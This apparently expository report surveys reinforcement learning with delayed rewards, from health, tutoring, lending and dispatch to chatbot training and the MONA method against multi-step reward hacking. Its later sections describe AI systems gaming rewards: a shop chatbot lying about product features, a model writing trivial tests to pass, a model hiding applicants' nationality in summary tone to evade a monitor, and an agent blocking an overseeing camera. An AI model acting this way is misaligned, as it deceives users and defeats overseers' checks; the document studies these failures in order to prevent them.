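The researchers compared versions of the program on simulated patients based on 28 people from an earlier trial. A discount factor of 0.9 gave better results than 0.5. But even with 0.9, neither the standard program nor a version with potential-based shaping did better than sending suggestions at random half the time. The only version that did better combined this shaping with a method that divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions, using the steps, mood and app use recorded after each one. Its advantage was small unless suggestions had a strong effect.

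These results show that a long horizon achieves little by itself when a program receives one reward for a dozen decisions. They are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same causal diagram to build the program and the simulated patients. The trial was due to start in autumn 2026.

### Practice scores and exam scores

In the earlier tutor examples, giving the answer produced a correct exercise immediately, while giving a hint helped the student do better later. A school experiment has measured both immediate and later effects on students.

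*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each 90-minute maths session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without any help. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that was given the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only their books and notes.

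| Help during practice | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

A program that chose by practice score would prefer the ordinary chatbot to no chatbot, even though students learn less with it. It would still correctly rank the hinting version above the ordinary one. Asking students wouldn't have revealed the first mistake, because those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

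Neither chatbot learned its teaching method from the practice scores. The experiment shows that a short-term measure can be misleading, but it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning would produce a better tutor.

In *Efficient RL for Optimizing Conversation Level Outcomes with an LLM-Based Tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) trained an AI tutor by rewarding it when the student eventually solved the problem alone, instead of judging each message separately. Their program summarises the conversation so far as a short description of the student, which a learned policy uses to choose a general teaching move. A language model then writes the message. Training a policy to choose among a few kinds of move takes much less computing than training the language model to write every word. The method led to better long-term outcomes than prompting alone, but language models played the students,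 and they may not learn or forget as children do.

### Loans that lower a credit score

When a lender approves a loan, its reward is the profit or loss. The delayed effect is on the borrower's credit score, which rises after repayment and falls after a default, and so affects whether they can borrow again. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. If ρ is the probability that a person repays, a loan changes their score on average by

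Δ = c₊ρ − c₋(1−ρ)

Liu, Dean and colleagues illustrate the model with a gain of c₊ = 75 points for repayment and a loss of c₋ = 150 for default. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average if ρ is above 150/225, or two-thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender profits on average only when ρ is above 0.8. A lender that maximises profit therefore turns down some people who would benefit from a loan, but it doesn't lower anyone's expected score.

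Now suppose the lender has to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, a rule that fairness researchers call demographic parity. In the smaller group, 20% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 30% have a 0.7 chance and 50% have a 0.4 chance. Without the rule, the lender approves only the top 20%. The next table shows how the group's average score changes as the lender approves more people, starting with the safest.

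| Share of the group approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 80% | −5.25 |
| 100% | −17.25 |

A moderate increase in approvals helps the group, because it includes people with a 0.7 chance of repaying, whose scores rise by 7.5 points on average. If the lender approves more than about 54% of the group, the group does worse than it would without the rule, and above 71% its average score falls. The lender might well approve more than 71%. If the other group is nine times as large and 80% of its members have a 0.95 chance of repaying, the lender makes the most money under the rule by approving 80% of both groups and accepting losses on the smaller one.

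The rule leaves the group with lower scores and less access to credit in the next round, even though it looks fair when one counts approvals. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that this can also happen under equal opportunity, a rule that equalises approval rates among people who would repay. But a fairness rule can do a lot of good, particularly when the lender underestimates how likely a group is to repay and so lends it too little.

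They applied the model to real credit scores from about 300,000 people. They used the data to estimate how repayment varied with the score, but they assumed the score changes of 75 and 150 points. The study identifies a possible harm but doesn't measure how often it happens. It also follows borrowers for only one step, so it leaves out the effects of repeated lending.

### Where a taxi ride ends

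A ride-hailing company assigns trips to drivers every few seconds. The immediate reward is the fare, but each trip also determines where the driver ends up. *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Chinese company DiDi took this into account.

They used past trips to estimate V, the expected future income of a driver at each place and time of day. The system then scores each possible pairing of a driver and a trip by

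fare + γᵏV(destination, arrival time) − V(current place, current time)

where k is the length of the trip in time steps. This is the advantage of the trip. Suppose each step is ten minutes, γ is 0.9, and a driver's current position is worth 35. A 30-minute trip to a quiet suburb pays 30 and ends at a position worth 10, so it scores 30 + 0.729 × 10 − 35 = 2.3. A 20-minute trip to a busy station pays 24 and ends at a position worth 40, which gives 24 + 0.81 × 40 − 35 = 21.4. The fare alone favours the suburb, but the station is much better for the driver's total income. (The real system also spreads the fare over the length of the trip and discounts it.)

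Several drivers may have the same best trip, so the company uses an optimisation program to find the set of pairings with the highest total score.

In live tests in several cities, the method raised total fares and the share of requests completed by 0.5% to 5%, with the largest gains where there were many requests per driver. The values are approximate because they describe an average driver under past dispatching. If the system sends too many drivers to the station, being there is worth less than estimated from the old records. DiDi can correct for this by re-estimating V from new trips.

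### Delay, measurement and experiments

The length of the delay only partly explains why the evidence differs between these fields. The harm to students appeared within 90 minutes, but a system that recorded only practice answers would not have detected it.

| Decision | Usual delay | How well the state is known | Scope for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of treatments | Weeks to a year | Symptoms recorded, home life often not | Randomised trials, with few decisions per patient |
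| Health prompts | Days to weeks | Fatigue inferred from messages and app use | Easy to randomise every prompt |
| Tutoring | Minutes to months | Skill inferred from answers | Possible in schools |
| Lending | Months to years | Scores recorded, but repayment unknown for rejected applicants | Costly for lenders and borrowers |
| Ride dispatch | Minutes to hours | Time and location known closely | Easy to repeat |

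DiDi had short delays between decisions and their effects, a well-measured state and millions of trips, so it could learn the value of a position and test the result on the same service. Health apps have almost as much freedom to experiment, but they can't observe how tired of prompts a person is. The first HeartSteps trial had 7,770 decision times from only 37 people.

Much of the other evidence for reinforcement learning in these fields comes from simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that the method's successes have depended on accurate simulators. It also notes that reinforcement learning researchers usually control how their data is generated, while economists often have to use records of choices that people made for unrecorded reasons. Doctors' treatment records also leave out the reasons for their choices.

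### Learning sepsis treatment from old records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. A dose that improves blood pressure now can damage organs later, so reinforcement learning seems well suited to choosing doses.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy on records of about 17,000 patients. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, and the policy recommended a combination every four hours. The reward depended on whether the patient survived. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the policy's recommendations.

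This comparison has the same weakness as the charity study that compared donations when the recommended and actual mailings matched. Doctors give unusual doses to unusually ill patients, so if the program recommends typical doses, the patients whose treatment matches will tend to have been healthier before treatment. Adjusting for recorded measurements can remove some of this bias, but a doctor may also react to something that was never recorded.

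Researchers can instead give more weight to patients whose whole treatment resembles the new policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that the result may then depend on very few patients. Suppose doctors choose the recommended combination half the time, independently at each step. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, so about one patient in 262,000 would match throughout, and a database of 17,000 would probably contain none. Some methods fill the gap with a model of how patients respond, but they depend on that model being right.

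Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the program's recommendations for individual patients made medical sense. The program's goal, survival, is a better target than blood pressure over the next four hours. But we can't tell from the records whether its policy would save more patients than their doctors did.

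## Does rewarding single replies make language models worse over a whole conversation?

A company that trains a chatbot can generate as many new conversations as it can pay for, whereas a hospital can't rerun a patient's treatment with different doses. The hard part is deciding what to score. Developers have typically scored one reply at a time, which turns a conversation into a series of separate one-step problems.

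### The reply as a single action

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see a prompt with two replies and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model that gives each reply a score r. Under the standard formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so a lead of one point means 73%.
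3. The language model writes replies to many prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

In training that rewards single replies, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the whole reply, and the reward model predicts the immediate reward. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of training as a contextual bandit with a horizon of one step.

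A reply can contain hundreds of tokens, so one could also call it a long sequence of decisions. Methods such as GRPO give every token credit for the score of the finished reply, so training can reinforce an opening sentence that leads to a good ending. But the horizon ends with the reply, so a sentence gets no credit for prompting the user to supply a missing fact.

For a self-contained maths question, this is the right horizon, because nothing follows the answer. (The problems used to test ROVER were of this kind.)

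A one-reply horizon is too short when the reply changes what the user says, learns or wants next. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. If the model guesses, it is right half the time. If it asks which meaning the user intended, it gets no reward now but gives the right answer on the next turn 95% of the time. Scoring only the current reply gives the guess 0.5 on average and the question 0.

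Whether the model should guess or ask depends on how often it recovers from a wrong guess. With γ = 0.9 per turn, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. If the user corrects a wrong guess and the model then succeeds 95% of the time, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.93, so the short-sighted choice is also the best one. If the model recovers only 40% of the time, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.68, and the model should ask.

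Many chatbot tests can't detect this loss. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, points out that benchmarks such as MT-Bench fix the user's messages in advance. A bad guess therefore doesn't change what the user says next.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues built a simulated lesson in which one language model taught a topic to another. Each student preferred a certain way of learning, such as class discussion, but the teacher didn't know the student's preference at the start. In single-turn training, a language model compared two possible replies at the same point in a lesson, while in multi-turn training it compared two complete lessons.

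A larger model, Gemini Ultra, then judged 1,000 new lessons from each teacher. The teacher trained with multi-turn RLHF beat the one trained with single-turn RLHF in 55% of comparisons when the teachers had 770 million parameters, and in 82% when they had 3 billion. A second multi-turn method repeatedly compared pairs of the current model's own lessons instead of using a fixed reward model. It beat single-turn RLHF in 72% of comparisons at the smaller size and over 90% at the larger.

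As a compromise, Shani and colleagues also took two replies from the same point in a lesson, continued each lesson to the end, and labelled the replies by which lesson turned out better. The teacher trained on these labels did no better than the ordinary single-turn one, according to a smaller judge. One explanation they offer is that the labels go out of date as the teacher changes, like the returns in policy iteration.

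Language models played the students and the judges, and the final judge was the model that had supplied the training preferences. The experiment shows that multi-turn training did better in that judge's assessment, which may not mean that a child would learn more.

### Simulating the next few turns

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. A second language model plays a user with a hidden goal for a few more turns. The conversation's score is the sum of task success, a penalty for length, and a rating of how well the assistant engaged the user. Averaging this score over several continuations gives an estimate of the reply's action value that counts only those few turns.

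In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code immediately and assumes the user wants to convert everything to lower case and drop common words. An alternative reply asks about these choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on a test of correctness, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Once the score includes two or three simulated turns, the question scores clearly higher, because the user's answers lead to a correct program.

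Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the same model before training, with and without an instruction to ask questions.

| Simulated task | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

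Next, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished in 10.4% less time. They took longest with the model that had only an instruction to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating its questions.

These comparisons don't show how much the longer horizon helped, because neither of the other assistants had any extra training. A separate test on document writing addressed this by keeping the training method the same and changing only the reward. All the versions with simulated turns did better than those with immediate rewards. That test used simulated users, so the human study can't confirm its result.

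The training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a set of questions it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### Trying again after a wrong answer

Even a maths question can take several turns if the user says the answer is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, gave models up to five attempts at each problem, with no feedback except a request to try again. A model trained on single attempts repeated the same wrong answer all five times on about 70% of the problems it failed to solve.

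Training on single attempts concentrates probability on a few answers, which is useful when only the first attempt counts. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, two independent attempts will match at least 81% of the time. To avoid repeating a failed answer, the model has to use the fact that it failed, and single-attempt training doesn't reward this.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained models on sequences of up to five attempts. They rewarded a correct answer less the later it came, and penalised repeated answers. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly within five attempts. All the training used maths problems, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge.

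| Model size and test | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, maths | 10.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| 3 billion, maths | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| 7 billion, maths | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| 1.5 billion, MMLU | 52.3% | 43.8% | 60.9% |
| 3 billion, MMLU | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 72.3% | 73.4% | 80.5% |

In maths, training on single attempts made every model much better over five turns, despite the repeated answers, but it harmed the two smaller models on general knowledge. Multi-turn training helped in all six rows. We can't attribute this to the longer horizon alone, because the training also gave the models practice with conversations that contained their own mistakes, which single-attempt training never produces. The largest model Liu and colleagues trained had 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ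 in bigger ones.

### Answering before the question is complete

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Researchers simulate this by splitting a maths problem into pieces and revealing one per turn. A model that answers after the first piece has to invent the missing facts, and it may keep using them after the user supplies the real ones.

*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations more often ended with a correct answer when the model made its first attempt later. Standard training on complete problems made models more likely to answer straight away. It still raised their accuracy on the split problems, from 17.0% to 26.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.4% to 47.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one, presumably because they had become better at maths.

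Their own method removes one or two facts from some of the training problems. The model earns a reward on these if it asks, hedges or declines to answer, and earns nothing if it attempts a solution. Accuracy on the split problems rose further, to 32.8% and 55.4%. (The paper advertises an average improvement of 75%, but that is relative to the untrained models. Relative to standard training, the improvement averages about 22%.)

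ICPO still rewards one reply at a time. It works because its designers decided in advance that asking questions is valuable when facts are missing, and included that value in the immediate reward. The toothbrushing project's immediate reward similarly included a penalty for sending too many prompts.

Conversely, rewarding the whole conversation doesn't guarantee that a model will wait for the information it needs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on complete conversations. They rewarded only a correct final answer, so the model could get a reward only by attempting one. Accuracy on problems split across several messages, as a percentage of accuracy when the model saw everything at once, rose from 58.8% to 64.3%. But when missing information made a problem unsolvable, the model recognised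 this only 17.4% of the time, down from 23.0%.

The researchers then withheld information in 10% of the training conversations and rewarded the model for declining to answer those, which raised the two scores to 71.9% and 68.4%. When they increased the share to 50%, the model declined 92.8% of unsolvable problems. But its relative accuracy on solvable problems fell to 27.4%, because it had learned to decline too readily.

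### A longer horizon with a faulty reward

No program can check a counselling session the way one can check whether a maths answer is right, so the developer has to rely on a reward model, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a counsellor, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, October 2026). During single-turn training, the reward model's score kept rising, but the counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies started with "Okay", up from almost none.

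Multi-turn training did not prevent this, even though a reward model given several replies in a row can detect the repetition. The researchers let the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient, scored each one in light of the conversation so far, and used the average as the reward. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Some of the same bad habits recurred, such as asking several questions at once.

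If the reward model overrates a certain kind of reply, the average of four such scores overrates it too, which explains this result. The experiment lengthened the horizon but used the same reward model, and nobody measured whether the patient was better off at the end, so we can't infer from it how training on a real outcome would turn out.

Collecting better preferences didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the bad habits, but the counsellor mostly learned different ones that exploited the reward. Results improved when another language model inspected the replies during training and wrote penalties for new habits as they appeared. With these penalties, single-turn training ended with a MindEval score of 3.80. In this case, repairing the reward helped more than lengthening the horizon.

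### Long tasks with a result that a program can check

Developers now rely much less on preference scores for technical work. According to Baldo and colleagues, the standard reward in maths and coding comes from checking the answer or running software tests, and developers can train on such rewards for much longer before the model starts to exploit them.

These checks also suit agents, which take many actions before they finish a task. Suppose an agent fixes a bug by reading some files, running a program, editing the code and running the tests. Reading a file fixes nothing by itself, so its one-step reward would be zero. If the final test result counts towards every action that led to it, as in the return labels described earlier, the agent gets credit for finding the cause of the bug. The reward then has the right horizon, but it is hard to tell which actions mattered when a long series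 of them produces only one result.

Code that passes its tests today may still be difficult for the next programmer to change, and a reward given when the tests finish doesn't reflect that difficulty.

### Ratings that come too early

A user's opinion can be a poor guide to the later result even when the user is real. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

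In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* traces the problem to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other rewards. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in live tests liked it, so OpenAI released it. The live tests had the same weakness as the reward, since both relied on what people thought at the time.

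OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a diagnosis after the event. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the same idea in a controlled setting. They simulated a shop where a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The chatbot knows the specifications and the customer doesn't. The customer's true benefit is:

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature they need
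- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid

For example, a customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 gets 0.8.

When the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did.

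The researchers then changed only the timing of the rating. After the chat, the simulated customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated how the purchase turned out, and the customer then rated the chatbot. Satisfaction and true benefit now rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no product had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues report that the method also improved both measures in a study with human participants.

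A rating at the end of a chat depends partly on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so a lie can't improve it. The simulation can therefore help even if it isn't perfectly accurate.

### Months of use

Some effects take far longer to appear than a disappointing purchase. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), argues that developers rely too heavily on immediate satisfaction when they train chatbots. The paper reviews research on thinking skills, relationships, emotional health, and people's sense of identity and control.

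Some of the cited studies find that early benefits can come with later costs. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, AI made the doctors more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Other research suggests that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a relationship after an argument. But companion chatbots can reduce long-term loneliness, particularly for people who already have some social contact.

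The paper contains no experiment of its own, and most of the research it reviews concerns the effects of using AI, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from training on immediate ratings. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is only one of several causes. In the school experiment described earlier, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, which supports part of their case, but that experiment didn't test the training method either.

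They propose training models on signals that cover whole conversations, then days, months and years, and balancing these against immediate usefulness, but they don't offer a working method. Diary studies and repeated surveys are too slow and expensive to supply enough feedback for training, and the results usually arrive after the developer has finished the model. It is also hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular chatbot behaviour.

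Denton and colleagues also ask who decides what is good for the user. A student who wants an answer tonight may not welcome a chatbot that gives only hints, and people disagree about what a good life involves.

Recommendation systems show that rewarding longer-term outcomes can still have bad results. Companies moved from counting clicks to measuring whether people kept coming back, but people also come back to products they feel unable to stop using. If a chatbot company rewarded its model for subscription renewals a year later instead of immediate thumbs-up ratings, the model could get more reward by making people dependent on it.

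## When is it safer to optimise only the next step?

A chatbot that earns subscription renewals by making people dependent on it is exploiting a faulty reward, which AI researchers call reward hacking. This takes many conversations, and the early ones earn no reward by themselves, so training only on immediate rewards would not encourage the chatbot to start. When nobody can specify the long-run reward correctly, a short horizon can therefore be safer, even if the model performs somewhat worse.

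### Blocking the camera

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call an exploit multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. Their simplest example, Camera Dropbox, is a small simulated grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when a box falls into the hole in its view, so the agent normally gets the reward only once. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push more than one box into the hole.

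Suppose pushing in one box takes 5 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes 15. The total rewards are 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent that maximises total reward blocks the camera. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to block it, because doing so reduces its reward by 0.01, as any other move does. But it also has no incentive to start moving a box towards the hole.

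### Foresight from an overseer

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) fills this gap with a forecast. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how much each action is likely to help later. The agent then takes the action with the highest

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't count towards the action. This is the one-action lookahead described earlier, with the overseer's forecast in place of a learned value function.

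In Camera Dropbox, the approval is the value of the next state to a well-behaved policy that pushes in only one box. Suppose that policy needs 5 more moves. A move towards the hole leaves 4, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A move towards the camera leaves 6 and scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. Blocking the camera gains no approval, because the well-behaved policy wouldn't take advantage of it. (If a far-sighted agent received the same forecasts through potential-based shaping, it would still block the camera, since such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.)

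Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent can gain by influencing its current reward and approval, but not by influencing later rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

The researchers tested horizons from 1 to 50 steps. With a one-step horizon and accurate forecasts, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone, but with long horizons it blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but some horizons still gave the intended behaviour. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's developers, puts those horizons at roughly 5 to 15 steps and says he expects systematic errors to be more dangerous than random ones.

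### Easy tests and biased loans

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards at each step. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The second reward was the share of these tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for long code.

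After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to make the tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward in training, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

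Filan questioned this result because an easy test is still correct, so it should earn full marks at the first step under MONA too. Lindner replied that MONA gives the model no extra reward for easy tests, and that the grader probably scored thorough ones higher despite its instructions. The researchers didn't try a grader without this bias, so the bias may explain part of MONA's success.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Deciding by cash flow gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

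MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher without triggering the monitor, because the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote a positive summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, citing the low ratio of debt to income, but a negative one for an otherwise identical English teacher, citing very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the score from ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, while MONA's didn't change.

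### Forecasts that let the exploit back in

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms the forecast. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a separate, fixed model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because that led the fixed model to make the rewarded decision. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn against basing approval on observed or simulated outcomes. They prefer foresight even for sycophancy, although simulated outcomes helped with the shop chatbot described earlier.

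Even a perfect forecast of the faulty reward can be harmful. If the approval comes from the values of the policy with the highest total reward, an agent trained with MONA blocks the camera too.

Filan says the danger arises when an overseer knows that an action will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the bad method behind it. An overseer who doesn't expect the reward won't approve the action, and one who also understands the method can reject it. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is unlikely when people reason through a plan themselves, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders might spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why.

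### What MONA gives up

If the approval is based on the overseer's own expected results, MONA is a single round of policy improvement on the overseer, so it can earn more reward than the overseer would. But it can miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so they would probably not have approved it in training. Lindner is still optimistic about uses such as research, because it is often easier to recognise a good proposal than to think of one.

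MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that only listed the expected answer to each test. Sycophancy is another example, since a flattering reply earns its rating immediately. Lindner regards ordinary training on ratings of single replies as already close to MONA. Single-step exploits are usually easier to spot than multi-step ones, but only if the steps are small. If one step is a whole day's work, an agent has plenty of room for an exploit within it.

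In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommended it for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal forecasts with learned ones. One simple model estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to an exploit. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The first two rows below come from data the original researchers released, and the third is Heath's best run with learned approval.

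| Training method | Exploits the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned forecasts | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned version trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to exploit it, so the 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

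### A one-step learner that invests in the future

Training on one-step rewards may not be enough if something else in the development process favours long-run gains. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this with a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1.

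| Previous move | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, but at any single step defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. A program with γ = 0 should therefore defect, and it did when it used a standard learning algorithm.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each program still learned with γ = 0, yet large populations often ended up cooperating. Programs that cooperated tended to earn more, so they were more likely to be copied. This happened even when replacement was based on only one reward, because a program inclined to cooperate had probably cooperated the step before.

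Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It couldn't observe its previous move, so it averaged rewards from different situations. Cooperating earned about 0 while the program mostly cooperated, and defecting earned about −0.5 while it mostly defected. These averages can make cooperating look as good as defecting. With separate averages for each previous move, the program would have found that defecting was better after either one.

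A company applies similar selection if it trains several one-step recommenders, runs each for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks. A recommender that happens to make its users more predictable is more likely to be kept. Similarly, a developer who trained many MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would favour any that happened to block the camera.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving the programs between separate copies of the game, so that a different program got the benefit of each cooperative move. This greatly reduced cooperation. The same remedy didn't work in a simulated news service, where showing people a type of article increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Selecting recommenders for accurate click predictions made users' interests change faster and further, but interests also changed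 without selection, because the recommendations affected users either way.

### How recommenders change their users

A recommender can therefore change people without any incentive to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them after seeing some. The first conspiracy video earns a reward of −100, and each later one earns 100. A recommender that looks more than two steps ahead shows Bob the videos, while a myopic one doesn't. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies, every video earns 100 immediately, so the myopic recommender keeps showing them.

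An earlier simulation measured how large such changes might be. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) modelled users whose tastes move towards the content they expect to see. Some tastes made users more predictable, and so easier to engage. The researchers scored the items users chose by their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained "penalised" recommenders, whose reward used all three scores instead of only the first.

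| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but largely by changing what people liked. The myopic one shifted tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, as a side effect of offering what would engage people that day.

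With the penalised reward, which counted changes in taste, looking ahead was better again. The three scores add up to about 16 for the far-sighted recommender and 13 for the myopic one. Looking ahead was harmful only when the reward ignored changes in taste. However, the penalised recommenders trained on the same measures that the researchers used to judge them. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing people's tastes, which may not be true of every real service.

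## How can one tell whether a problem needs long-run optimisation?

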